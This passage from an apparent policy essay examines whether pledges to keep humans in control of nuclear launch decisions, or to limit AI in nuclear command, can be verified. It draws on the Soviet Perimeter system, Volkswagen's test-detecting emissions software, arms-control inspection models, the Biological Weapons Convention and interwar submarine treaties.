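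Some of these premises are stronger than others. The claim about identical hardware holds for many computers, but engineers could instead build the human step into a circuit. The claim about a single setting holds only for some designs. If people assess the warning, choose the targets and carry the order by hand, a state would have to replace a whole organization to automate the process, and would probably want to test the result.

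Inspecting code is intrusive, and access alone might not be enough. Lin explains that a modern AI model stores what it has learned in a vast set of numbers that people generally cannot interpret. An inspector could read every number and still not know how the model would judge an unfamiliar radar signal. Programmers can, however, write the approval step as ordinary code that another programmer can read. The inspector would have more trouble confirming that this code was connected to the missiles and would still be there the following week.

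### Lin's conclusion and how far it reaches

Lin concludes that any international agreement to limit AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable". In past arms control, he writes, a country could generally see the weapons being limited. AI development happens indoors, where satellites cannot see it. On-site inspectors would learn little, because they would have to view the running code, and a determined adversary could easily disguise its purpose.

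He is writing about a limit on AI capabilities, including those that might help a country destroy its rival's nuclear forces in a first strike. He discusses the human-control pledges separately and calls them useful but too vague. He does not rely on Lamberth and Scharre's earlier point that code can be replaced after an inspection. The argument still applies to a human-authorization rule wherever the authorization is a step in software, and it may apply even more strongly, since a single setting is easier to hide than a large AI program.

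The difficulty of observing human authorization from outside does not apply to every rule that would keep humans in control. Suppose two countries agreed that a person must close a hand-operated switch before current could reach a missile's ignition system. An inspector would examine wiring instead of code, and the owner could not remove the switch by changing the software. The inspector would still have to look for a second circuit that bypassed the switch, but that is a more familiar problem.

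A rule could also prohibit a type of weapon. McGuire says he would be comfortable, for the foreseeable future, with a firm line against fully autonomous nuclear weapons. He mentions American concern about Poseidon, a Russian nuclear-armed underwater vehicle with no crew. A ban on autonomous operation would raise the software problem again, because inspectors could not tell from outside whether Poseidon had to wait for an order before attacking. A ban on all such uncrewed nuclear vehicles would be a capability limit, and inspectors could count the vehicles. Another rule could require each state to keep records showing that a human had approved an attack, which others could check afterwards.

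Lin's conclusion therefore holds for a rule about what software will do, if a rival wants high confidence before anything is launched. But "unverifiable" is too strong for the whole range of possible rules. Even for software, the conclusion covers only what satellites and inspectors could find. Governments also learn about each other's systems from spies, intercepted messages and people who have left the service. Much of what outsiders know about Perimeter, the best-known attempt to automate nuclear retaliation, came from people who had worked on it.

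### Perimeter

The Soviet Union built Perimeter, often called the Dead Hand, to order retaliation if a nuclear attack killed its leaders. It tested the system in 1984 and put it into service soon afterwards. Most people in the West heard of it only in 1993, when Bruce Blair, an American specialist in nuclear command, wrote about it.

Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet missile officer who had worked on the system, described it as partly automatic. The high command would switch it on during a crisis. Sensors would monitor for signs of nuclear explosions, such as tremors and radiation, while the system checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it could not, a small group of officers in a deep bunker would gain the power to launch command rockets, which would fly over the country and broadcast launch orders to the surviving missiles. Other accounts describe the same sensors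 and rockets but no officers, so the system, once switched on, could order a launch by itself. Some former officials say designers proposed a fully automatic version and the military rejected it.

A system that requires human authorization would need nearly the same equipment as one that doesn't. Foreign sensors could detect the test flight of a command rocket, and satellites might photograph its silo or the antennas around a bunker, but these observations would not show whether an officer had to give the final command. Insiders' accounts have not settled the question, since they still conflict decades later. Even a reliable witness can describe the system only as it was when he knew it.

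Perimeter also shows that compliance with a pledge can depend on its wording. In the fully automatic version, the high command would still have chosen to switch the system on. A government could argue that this preserved human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons", the phrase in the Biden–Xi statement. The broader American wording would be harder to satisfy even with officers in the bunker, because the broadcast orders were meant to launch missiles without action by the missile crews.

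### Volkswagen's emissions software

By contrast, outsiders uncovered a deception in the software of Volkswagen's diesel cars without examining the code. American regulators measured exhaust in laboratories, where a car ran on rollers through a standard driving pattern. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that recognized the test from the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the running time of the engine and the air pressure. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during a test and reduced them in normal driving, when the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

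Researchers at West Virginia University had found the discrepancy the year before by driving three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, while the third car, from another manufacturer, mostly complied. Volkswagen recalled its cars in December 2014 and updated the software. California's regulator tested them again and found that emissions on the road were still too high. The company admitted the deception only when regulators made clear they would not approve its 2016 models without an explanation.

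The case weakens the premise that an inspector has to read the code. It was enough to measure the cars' behavior in conditions that the software did not recognize as a test. This method still worked after the software was updated, because the regulator could take the cars back onto the road.

Inspectors of nuclear launch systems would mostly lack these advantages. Anyone could buy a Volkswagen, and every drive produced the exhaust that the law limited. A launch computer produces nothing to measure in peacetime, and no rival can take one away for testing. Its owner could stage a demonstration in which an officer refused to approve a launch and nothing happened. But like Volkswagen's laboratory tests, a demonstration can be cheated, and the owner would not even need software to detect it, since technicians could set the computer to require approval that morning.

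A rival may observe thousands of attacks by armed drones, but the damage from a drone, like that from a missile, does not show whether a person approved the attack.

### Limiting the risk of an accident instead

In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) agree that there is "no simple way to verify these commitments". They propose that states limit the probability of an accidental nuclear launch, perhaps to less than one in 10 million per year, and that each state decide how to meet the target. They base this on American regulation of nuclear power, where engineers map the sequences of failures that could cause an accident and estimate the probability of each.

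For example, suppose an AI system produces false evidence of an attack once every ten years. Backup systems fail to correct it one time in 100, operators fail to notice it one time in 100, and the leader acts on it one time in 100. If these failures are independent, the annual risk is

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0000001,

or one in 10 million. Removing the operators' check raises it to one in 100,000. The numbers are invented, but the method makes clear how much a particular human step contributes to safety. It could also reveal that a human who approves nearly everything adds very little.

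A rival would find the risk target no easier to verify than a promise of human control. Nuclear regulators can enter a power plant, examine its equipment and collect records of failed pumps and valves. A rival would need similar access to warning systems and launch crews to check the estimates. The safety record would not be enough either, because showing with 95 percent confidence that the risk was below one in 10 million per year would take about 30 million years without an accident. Saltini and Pan accept that states may find the risk impossible to quantify confidently, but think the attempt would still expose the weakness of a bare promise of human control. Their proposal would help a government examine its own system more than it would help another government check it.

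### The talks on autonomous conventional weapons

The most developed negotiations on an automation limit concern conventional weapons. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts arms considered excessively injurious or indiscriminate. By September 2026 a group of government experts had produced "elements for an instrument". Human Rights Watch (2026) and other campaigners wanted the convention's review conference, held from 16 to 20 November, to begin a year of negotiations on a binding protocol.

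The conference instead gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. Anews reported that the UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement and said a binding agreement remained possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity, noting that 163 states had supported a call for negotiations the month before. Procedural disputes also prevented the conference from reviewing how states were carrying out the existing convention.

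Some proposals in these talks would be easier to check than others. Su and colleagues summarize a 2024 UN report in which states listed what human operators need to be able to do, such as restrict a weapon's targets, operating time and area, and deactivate it. An opponent might notice a drone attacking outside the permitted area or flying for longer than the permitted time. The opponent would find it much harder to establish that the operator had "sufficient information" to comply with international law, another requirement in the report. Pakistan's 2024 proposal included a national mechanism for oversight and investigation, which would leave each state to investigate its own forces.

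Even a binding protocol might not provide for inspections. The ban on blinding lasers is a protocol to the same convention and has none.

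## Capabilities and intentions in judging a rival

A state that cannot verify a rival's promise to require human authorization still has to decide whether to rely on it. An old rule in military planning is to judge a rival by what it can do, because outsiders cannot see its intentions, and those may change before anyone can prepare. A planner who followed this rule would ignore the promise and assess what the rival's missiles could destroy.

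The rule suits the strengths of intelligence services. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Yarhi-Milo, 2013) quotes the intelligence scholar Mark Lowenthal, who points out that armed forces occupy identifiable garrisons in numbers too large to hide, and must exercise from time to time. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, said that intelligence is "much better at counting heads than divining what is going on inside them". He recalled that from the mid-1960s the United States knew roughly how many warheads the Soviet Union had, but not what its leaders planned to do with them.

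The political scientist John Mearsheimer turns the rule into a theory. He argues that leaders must "assume the worst" about a rival's intentions because no authority stands above states to protect them. On this view, a state's power largely determines how aggressive it can be.

### Singer's formula

In 1958 another political scientist, J. David Singer, combined the two considerations in a formula:

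perceived threat = estimated capability × estimated intent.

*The origin of threat assessment* identifies Singer's work as the apparent source of an equation that defense analysts still use, in which perceived threat is the product of capability and intent. If either factor is zero, so is the perceived threat. Singer was writing about disarmament and proposed that states transfer their weapons to the United Nations, which would have reduced their capability. Greenhough observes that the Cold War threat disappeared instead because the hostile intent ended when the Soviet Union collapsed.

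The formula has no natural units, so this example measures capability in warheads and intent as a probability. Suppose a rival has 1,000 warheads and a planner puts the chance that it means to use them at 0.1. The perceived threat is 1,000 × 0.1 = 100. A planner who cannot estimate intent and sets it to its worst value, 1, gets 1,000. The table shows how each planner would respond if the rival made a promise credible enough to halve the estimate of intent, or dismantled 300 warheads.

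| What the rival does | Threat if the planner estimates intent | Threat if the planner assumes the worst |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 1,000 |
| Makes the promise | 50 | 1,000 |
| Dismantles 300 warheads | 70 | 700 |
| Does both | 35 | 700 |

A planner who assumes the worst judges a rival only by its warheads. Such a planner would give the rival no credit for a promise to require human authorization or a promise never to use nuclear weapons first.

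This planner will rarely be fooled by a false promise but may provoke a rival that has no wish to attack. The planner sees a threat of 1,000 and so has a strong reason to build more weapons, which the rival's planners will then count. Singer (1970), in *Tensions, Political Settlement and Disarmament*, thought it hard to deny that arms and tensions influence each other, although nobody had explained the relationship well.

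The formula also leaves out accidents. If a rival has no wish to attack, its intent is zero and so is the perceived threat, even if its launch computer would fire on a false alarm.

### Signals, indices and costs

Scholars disagree about whether states can learn enough about one another's intentions to avoid having to assume the worst. In 1970, the American political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished between signals and indices, a distinction that still shapes the debate. As Snyder (2000) explains in *Robert Jervis*, a signal is an easy-to-make statement of what an actor intends, while an index is evidence that is too hard to fake or too much a part of the actor's basic character to be faked. A speech about peace is a signal, because an aggressor could give the same speech. Withdrawing an army from a conquered country is closer to an index, because an aggressor would be giving up something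 it wanted.

Charles Glaser and Andrew Kydd are among the scholars who have developed this idea into a theory of costly signals. They argue that an action can reveal what type of state a rival is if a peaceful state would be willing to pay its cost and an aggressive one would not. Suppose being trusted is worth b to either type, and the action costs a peaceful state p and an aggressive state a. The action separates them if

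p < b < a.

Suppose a state gains 5 from being trusted, and that by giving up some offensive missiles a peaceful state would lose 2 and an aggressive state would lose 10. Only the peaceful state gives them up. Both would make a speech if it had no downside for either, so the rival would learn nothing from it.

A promise to require human authorization reveals little about a state's intentions if nobody can check it, because an aggressive state could make the promise and secretly keep an automatic launch mode. Even a verified limit might not distinguish an aggressive state from a peaceful one. A peaceful state that feared a surprise attack on its leaders could want automatic retaliation just as much, and the Soviet Union built Perimeter to retaliate. Glaser's argument that arms control can reassure a rival applies best when offensive weapons are visibly different from defensive ones and verification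 is effective, but a limit on automation may meet neither condition.

Words alone can sometimes be informative. Trager (2010) argues in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* that a state making a threat risks damaging its whole relationship with the other side, so a state that cares little about the issue has a reason not to threaten. This reasoning does not apply well to reassurance. A promise to keep humans in control does not usually damage a relationship, and a false promise would do so only if somebody exposed it.

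Rosato is more pessimistic. In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014), he argues that neither a state's domestic characteristics nor its behavior reliably reveals its intentions. In a later book, he contends that great powers mistrusted each other even in periods usually remembered for trust, such as the end of the Cold War. Glaser, Kydd and two other scholars responded to the 2014 article in *Correspondence* (2015).

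Part of the disagreement is about how much certainty a state needs. Suppose a government thinks a rival is equally likely to be peaceful or aggressive. It then sees the rival take a step that 80 percent of peaceful states would take, but only 20 percent of aggressive ones. The chance that the rival is aggressive falls from 50 percent to

(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.2.

The government has learned a good deal, which supports the theory of costly signals. Yet a 20 percent chance of aggression may still be too high for a government to leave itself open to attack. Rosato's policy brief, *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, makes the stronger claim that great powers cannot be confident that one another's intentions are peaceful, and so feel compelled to arm.

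### How officials have judged their rivals

Yarhi-Milo tested these theories against what officials wrote and said at the time. She reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports and interviewed former officials. Her three cases were American assessments of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and Ronald Reagan's second term, and British assessments of Nazi Germany before the Second World War. She studied which evidence officials used to decide whether a rival was expansionist, opportunistic or content with the status quo, not whether their conclusions were right.

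Officials' views should have shifted as the rival's forces grew or shrank if they judged its intentions by its capabilities, or after events such as an invasion or the signing of a treaty if they judged by costly behavior. Yarhi-Milo's third explanation, "selective attention", predicted that leaders would favor vivid information and evidence that fitted their own beliefs, while intelligence services would focus on the military forces they spent most of their effort tracking. For each case, she compared the timing of changes in officials' views with these predictions, then checked the reasons officials gave.

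The intelligence services mostly judged intentions from military strength. American agencies that considered the Soviet Union stronger also expected it to behave more aggressively. In April 1938, Britain's military chiefs estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. Seven months later, the British military attaché in Berlin, also reasoning from German readiness, correctly predicted war in the autumn of 1939. The two estimates used the same kind of evidence but differed by more than two years.

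Yarhi-Milo also found circular reasoning in the American estimates. Analysts used assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate Soviet capabilities, then used those capabilities to infer intentions. In Singer's formula, the same missiles would then raise both estimated capability and estimated intent. If doubling a force also doubled the estimate of intent, the perceived threat would quadruple.

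In all three cases, political leaders relied heavily on personal impressions and did not treat the rival's arsenal as their main evidence. After meeting Adolf Hitler in September 1938, British prime minister Neville Chamberlain described him as "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Chamberlain abandoned this view only after Germany invaded Czechoslovakia the following March.

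Reagan's impressions of the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, formed over four summits, also helped change his mind. So did Soviet actions that required sacrifice, including the start of the withdrawal from Afghanistan in 1988. But Reagan's defense secretary, Caspar Weinberger, never found Gorbachev's sacrifices reassuring.

These findings fit neither side of the debate well. Leaders did not automatically assume the worst, though Mearsheimer thinks they should, and they also rarely agreed on which costly actions were credible. The evidence comes from only three cases, all involving Western democracies judging nondemocratic rivals. Yarhi-Milo chose such cases because too little material was available on how nondemocratic governments made these judgments.

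Analysts who judge intentions from military strength would learn little from a promise to require human authorization. A president might still believe the promise after hearing it from a trusted counterpart, and the Biden–Xi statement came from a meeting between the two leaders. Chamberlain's mistake is a good reason not to depend on that kind of trust.

### A standing disposition

A limit on automation does not fit neatly into either of Singer's factors. It is a standing disposition, a settled way in which an organization will respond to a warning whatever its leader wants that day. The same launch computer can wait for a person or act alone, so the limit is not a piece of hardware. It is also more than a leader's passing wish, because a military that requires human approval has to train officers, assign them to posts and sometimes build their switches into the launch circuit. The parts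 of this disposition change at very different speeds, so its overall pace of change may not fall between those of a leader's mind and a missile force.

Training creates habits that a new order cannot immediately remove. An officer who has spent years learning to question computer warnings will probably go on questioning them after the policy changes. But these habits offer protection only while the officer remains between the warning and the launch, and that protection is lost if a computer can bypass the warning center.

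A government could send a warning center's officers home in a day but might need years to train replacements. If tested software is ready to do their work, the government can remove the human check just as quickly. Otherwise, it must first develop the software or go without anyone to assess warnings.

Wiring is slow to change because technicians must physically rewire each missile. If a human-operated switch controls each of 400 missiles, and ten teams can each rewire one missile a day, bypassing all the switches takes 40 days. A software setting or a written order takes almost no time to change. A leader could also authorize a computer to use the launch codes as quickly as they could authorize a general.

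The slow parts protect the limit only if there is no faster way around them. A state's reversal time is therefore the time it needs to open its quickest route to an automatic launch. The table gives three routes with invented times.

| Route to an automatic launch | What the state must change | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Through the missile crews' equipment | Wiring at 400 missiles | 40 days |
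| Through a radio link that people now operate | Build and test an automatic transmitter | 6 months |
| Through an automatic mode already installed | One software setting | 10 minutes |

A state with all three routes can abandon its limit in ten minutes, however well it has trained its crews. A state that has never installed the automatic mode needs 40 days. The disposition therefore changes more slowly than a leader's mind in a state that would have to build its automatic system, but not in one that has already built the system and leaves it off. The comparison with missiles is also uncertain, because automating an entire chain from warning to launch might take longer than building another missile.

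Intelligence services also have more evidence to study on the slower parts than on a leader's private wishes. Forces have to exercise, so analysts may learn over several years which posts have crews and how those crews train. This evidence still could not rule out an automatic mode that nobody uses in exercises. Political leaders might also give it little weight. Yarhi-Milo expected them to neglect abstract evidence, such as military manuals, even when it was extremely reliable.

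### What a limit on weapons leaves out

A treaty that limits only capabilities does not regulate whether a launch requires a human decision. Two states could each deploy 700 launchers and pass every inspection, even if officers controlled every launch in one state and a computer could launch without them in the other. A planner who counted only weapons would rate the two states as equally dangerous.

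Requiring officers to review warnings before a launch could prevent more mistaken launches than a large cut in weapons. Suppose a false warning occurs once every ten years and an automatic system responds by launching all 1,000 of a state's missiles. On average, it launches 100 missiles a year by mistake. Cutting the force to 700 reduces the average to 70. Keeping all 1,000 missiles but adding officers who catch 99 out of 100 false alarms reduces it to one. Real officers might do much worse, but they would still lower the average more than the cut does if they caught over 30 percent of false alarms.

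Reducing the number of missiles could make automation more attractive. If the remaining missiles are easy to destroy on the ground, their owner has more reason to fear a surprise attack and to want to launch within minutes of a warning. Snyder writes that Jervis had a related worry during the Cold War, that American first-strike weapons would make both sides less secure.

Limits on capabilities can also help. A smaller force reduces the damage an accidental launch could do. A treaty that removes first-strike weapons but leaves each side with missiles that could survive an attack gives leaders more time to check a warning. Negotiators can therefore weaken the case for automatic launch by choosing which weapons to limit, even if they cannot verify a rule against it.

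## Why states refuse the access that would settle the question

A state could remove most doubts about its launch computers by letting a rival examine them at any time. States have rarely accepted anything close to this, even for ordinary weapons. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is because inspectors who see enough to detect cheating may also see enough to help their own government win a war.

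Coe and Vaynman argue that fear of secret cheating, the usual explanation, does not fully account for the shortage of arms agreements, because a state can dispel that fear by opening its territory to inspectors. Inspections cost little compared with an arms race, so both sides should prefer them unless openness itself is dangerous.

### How much access is enough and how much is too much

Their model has two states, one that might build a new weapon and one that monitors it. In each round, the first state decides whether to admit monitors, and later whether to invest secretly in the weapon. The monitoring state can respond with war or a build-up of its own. Both responses are costly, but the states can avoid them with a deal in which the first does not arm and the second offers it better terms in their other disputes.

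The first state will keep the deal only if it stands to lose at least as much from cheating as it expects to gain:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

Here k is the cost of trying to build the weapon, and λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds in one round. G is how much better off the state would be with the weapon than if it were caught and punished. S is the largest reward the monitoring state can offer and later withdraw. τ is the chance that monitors notice a failed attempt, and δ, slightly below 1, discounts the next round. Successful cheating also ends the reward, because the model assumes that a state with a new weapon will reveal it to gain bargaining power.

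Suppose S is 10, G is 40, k is 2 and λ is 0.2, and ignore δ. The right side is 0.2 × 40 − 2 = 6 and the left side is 2 + 8τ, so the monitoring state needs at least a 50 percent chance of noticing an attempt. The first state has to admit inspectors only if the monitoring state's satellites and spies can't provide that chance.

Inspections add a second condition, which is that the monitoring state must still prefer the deal to attacking with the help of what its inspectors have learned. In the table, the numbers for the two sites are invented, and the monitoring state would break the deal if its military gain from inspections exceeded 10. The table leaves out that greater access can also change the required chance of detection.

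| Access | Chance of detection | Military gain at an isolated factory | Military gain at a command bunker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 0 | 0 |
| Scheduled visits | 40% | 2 | 8 |
| Short-notice visits | 60% | 5 | 20 |
| Any place at any time | 95% | 15 | 50 |

Short-notice visits would work at the factory because they meet the 50 percent minimum and reveal little. None of the listed options works for the bunker, because scheduled visits are too weak to deter cheating and anything stronger reveals too much.

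A deal becomes impossible when deterring cheating takes more access than the inspected state can safely allow. Inspectors need more access when a weapon is small, quick to make or similar to something permitted. Less access is safe when they would find other secrets at the same site. Coe and Vaynman give the example of nuclear weapons. Inspectors could check a ban on producing nuclear material at a few large plants, but a ban on turning that material into bombs could require visits to many military bases, where the work is easy to disguise as conventional explosives testing.

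In Coe and Vaynman's model, some deal would always be possible if inspections gave no military advantage, even when one side could cheat quickly and the other could respond only slowly. They reason that without a deal the cheater would arm just as fast and its rival would respond just as slowly, so a perfectly monitored deal leaves the rival no worse off. That holds only if the rival keeps its forces as ready as they would have been without the deal. Nitze's standard, which requires detection in time to deny a cheater the benefit, still matters to a state that would relax its own forces in return.

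### Iraq, Britain and the superpowers

After the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq was under pressure to let UN inspectors confirm that it had given up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. By 1996 it had suspended its programs, planning to resume them once sanctions ended, but it still obstructed some inspections. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, argue that Saddam Hussein feared the inspectors would help overthrow him.

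Saddam Hussein had grounds for obstructing weapons inspectors. The United States was supporting his domestic opponents, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. The office responsible for hiding Iraq's weapons programs also ran Saddam's personal security, so inspectors who investigated one would learn about the other. Almost all the obstructed visits involved sites such as this office and his palaces. American officials interpreted the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

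Between the world wars, Britain resisted arms inspections that could expose its military weakness. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that inspectors might discover how far stocks of war material had dwindled. Ministers feared that the French would then see that Britain could not keep its promise to defend them. British resistance helped defeat proposals to limit armies and air forces. But the naval treaties survived without inspections because spies and journalists could see large warships under construction.

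During the Cold War, Soviet officials considered verification without disarmament equivalent to espionage, according to Krass's book for SIPRI. American officials also worried about protecting their own secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections for the INF Treaty, then concluded that it could not accept them itself. Negotiators later agreed on narrower inspections, including a sensor at a missile factory that could identify a banned missile without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Meanwhile, Soviet leaders had decided that their generals were mostly trying to hide waste and incompetence.

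These cases include both failed and successful negotiations, and in several, officials privately cited this fear. Coe and Vaynman add that the three arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming over two centuries, but this figure does not show how much of that arming better inspection methods would have prevented.

### Two dimensions of a technology

Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, trace much of the difficulty to two features of the technology itself. The first, distinguishability, is how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. When the two look alike, a verifier needs more access. The second, integration, is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When it is widely used, inspectors are more likely to learn secrets unrelated to the agreement.

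They studied 24 weapons technologies from the industrial era onward. Some changed enough over time to count more than once, which gave 29 cases.

| Military and civilian uses | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to tell apart | 2 cases, including long-range rockets since 1970. Agreements used various kinds of monitoring. | 16 cases, including warships and artillery. Many agreements relied on intelligence or restricted inspections. |
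| Hard to tell apart | 6 cases, including nuclear material. Some agreements succeeded through narrow rules or intrusive inspections. | 5 cases, including cyber weapons. Almost no agreements. |

Drones moved from one group to another as civilian and military models became increasingly alike. Before 2006, when the United States issued its first commercial drone license, few civilian drones existed and military models were easy to recognize. The overall pattern fits the theory, but only two cases are in the most favorable group, and Vaynman and Volpe themselves judged both the technologies and how well the outcomes matched their predictions.

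Missile silos are in the favorable group. In the early 1960s, Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos and the space rockets had become larger and visibly different. A proposed missile freeze failed in 1964, and Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites for the later success of SALT, but the missiles had also become easier to identify.

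Biological agents are hard to classify from outside. They have few military uses, but the equipment and knowledge needed to produce them are common in medicine and industry, so inspections risk exposing commercial secrets.

Vaynman and Volpe exclude communication and cryptographic systems, so launch software is not in their dataset. An outsider would find it almost impossible to tell permitted versions of the software from prohibited ones. States do let inspectors examine nuclear material, and a visit to a uranium plant reveals little about the rest of a country's forces. Inspectors at a launch center could learn how to disable the country's entire nuclear arsenal, so states have more reason to refuse them access, even though Vaynman and Volpe's criteria would group launch software with nuclear material because the software has only one use.

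### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 defines what it bans partly by purpose. States may keep biological agents for peaceful or protective work, such as developing vaccines, but not for weapons. Daley (2026) points out in *Proving the Negative* that the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. An inspector who found anthrax in a laboratory would still have to judge why it was there.

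The convention has no system for making that judgment. According to Vaynman and Volpe, negotiators left out verification because the Soviet Union would have found on-site inspections unacceptably intrusive. The United States had already decided to end its own biological weapons program, saw little military value in such weapons and expected the Soviet Union to have little reason to cheat. The Soviet government judged the weapons' value differently and invested heavily in a secret program.

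In 1979 anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Chayes writes in *Arms Control and Verification* (2021) that the outbreak remained a mystery until relations with the West improved and more information became available. Until then, other countries knew of an outbreak that might have resulted from a violation, but could not establish its cause.

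In 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention began negotiating a protocol to strengthen it, according to Whitehair and Brugger's *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its chief negotiator, Donald Mahley, objected in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (2001) that the draft would "not improve our ability to verify compliance" and would put security and business secrets at risk. The United States also opposed further efforts to negotiate such an agreement, according to Rissanen's *United States Rejects Protocol* (2001).

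If Mahley was right, the draft gave inspectors too little access to catch cheating but still exposed secrets, like the scheduled visits to the bunker in the earlier example. Others disagreed. Two weeks earlier, at the hearing where Mahley presented *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2001), the former American disarmament ambassador James Leonard had testified that the protocol would improve American security despite its flaws. Pearson, Dando and Sims called the rejection "a huge mistake" in *The US Rejection of the Composite Protocol* (2001). The talks failed partly because of the technology, but also because of disputes over export controls and defensive research.

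A ban that depends on purpose can still have inspections. Chemicals are also hard to classify, yet the Chemical Weapons Convention provides for intrusive visits. Vaynman and Volpe explain that the chemical industry was older and already heavily regulated, and had fewer valuable secrets left to protect. Biotechnology companies had much more to lose and strongly opposed inspections.

### Inspecting nuclear command

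The Coe–Vaynman model suggests that nuclear command would be among the hardest systems to open to inspectors. To confirm that missiles launch only on a human order, they would have to learn how that order works.

| What the inspector must confirm | What an attacker could learn |
|---|---|
| The equipment accepts only a genuine order | What a forged order would have to contain |
| The order can travel only by the declared routes | Which radio links and cables to jam or destroy |
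| Nothing launches if no order arrives | Whether killing the leaders would prevent retaliation |

The risk of forged orders depends on the system's design. A good cryptographic system stays secure even when an opponent knows how it works, as long as the keys stay secret, so an inspector could study the method without being able to forge a president's orders. But access to the equipment might reveal a flaw or a chance to tamper with it, and an attacker could block orders without a key, for example by cutting a cable. Blocking may therefore be the greater danger, since it could prevent a country from retaliating at all.

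One of the model's assumptions also fits poorly here. A state that builds a new missile may want to show it off, but a state that automates its launches could hide this indefinitely. Monitors would then have to detect successful cheating as well as failed attempts. In the earlier numerical example, the condition becomes 10τ ≥ 6, which raises the required chance of detection from 50 to 60 percent if the gain from cheating stays the same.

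Deterring a state that gained little from automation would take less monitoring. But a government might refuse even limited access if it feared that one visit could reveal how to disable its deterrent.

### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

Daley argues that better monitoring technology can make it harder for states to agree. His example is an agreement between the United States and China to declare large AI training runs, which inspectors might check by monitoring chips. Even limited reports could reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable a country's computers are. Better analysis would extract more from the same reports, and a government would also have to consider what future software might find in the stored data.

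He describes a feedback loop in which a government that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, which leaves its rival less certain about compliance. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country use that uncertainty to demand stricter and more intrusive checks, and this demand makes the first government more worried about spying.

Early spy satellites made agreement easier because they worked without the other side's permission, so a country was exposed to them whether or not it signed a treaty. But a state can avoid the exposure that comes with inspections and data exchanges by refusing the deal. Better analysis helps agreement when it improves the detection of cheating more than it improves spying, and Daley does not establish that it will always improve spying more.

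Daley also draws on the political scientist Nancy Gallagher, who studied test-ban negotiations from the Eisenhower to the Clinton administration. By his account, she argues that instruments determine what a verifier can detect, but political leaders decide how much remaining risk to accept. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year for a complete test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Neither number came from a scientific calculation. The treaty signed that year left out a ban on underground tests, which would have required the inspections.

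Opponents of a test ban also emphasized that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity. This was physically possible, but it was uncertain how easily a country could do it in secret. Supporters of a ban could stress the practical difficulties, while opponents could treat any remaining possibility as decisive.

Coe and Vaynman give domestic politics a smaller role than Gallagher does. They argue that skeptics at home are hard to satisfy because the inspections that would reassure them are usually too dangerous to accept. The INF negotiations support this argument, since safer inspections made a treaty possible. But the dispute over Soviet test yields supports Gallagher's view, since van der Vink and Paine attributed it more to political opposition to a test ban than to any weakness in seismology.

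### Revealing the answer without the secret

If inspections are dangerous because they reveal more than whether a state has complied, one remedy is to reveal only that. The sensor proposed for the INF Treaty worked roughly this way. A trusted third party could also inspect a site and report only a yes or no, but both governments would have to believe that it was impartial and that neither had infiltrated it. The CIA's penetration of inspection teams in Iraq gives governments good reason to doubt such assurances.

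Another method is the zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique that shows a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A state might use one to prove that a program contains an approval step without showing the program. Hash-sealed records would instead postpone disclosure until after an attack, when the state could open them.

Daley reports that recent research has measured and reduced information leaks in six limited verification tasks. Nobody has yet shown that these methods work across a whole agreement against a hostile government, which could combine the results with satellite images and other intelligence. He proposes that the inspected state at least be able to check what monitors collected, kept and passed on.

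Even with a proof about launch software, someone would have to examine the equipment for other ways to trigger a launch. A state may also want to keep the answer itself secret. If it proved that its missiles could never launch without an order from its leader, its rival would learn that killing the leader might prevent retaliation. The state could reduce this danger by giving several officers authority to order a launch, which would keep humans in control but increase the number of people who could start a nuclear war.

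## Submarine rules between the wars: limits on tonnage and limits on use

The London Naval Treaty of 1930 limited both the capability and the use of submarines. It capped the total submarine tonnage of the largest fleets and the size of each boat, and it restricted when a submarine could sink a merchant ship. It provided no inspections for either kind of limit. Because both kinds applied to the same weapon, they allow a fairly direct comparison of how each can be checked and how it fails. A sinking is much easier to notice than a change to launch software, so the use rule helps to show whether good evidence of a breach is enough to keep states following such a rule.

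### The terms

The treaty (text in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*) allowed the United States, the British Commonwealth and Japan 52,700 tons of submarines each at the end of 1936. No new submarine could exceed 2,000 tons or carry a gun above 5.1-inch caliber, but each navy could have three boats of up to 2,800 tons with 6.1-inch guns. One of France's three could be a 2,880-ton boat with 8-inch guns that it had already launched. The 52,700-ton limit did not fix the number of boats, so a navy could have 26 submarines of 2,000 tons or 52 of 1,000 tons.

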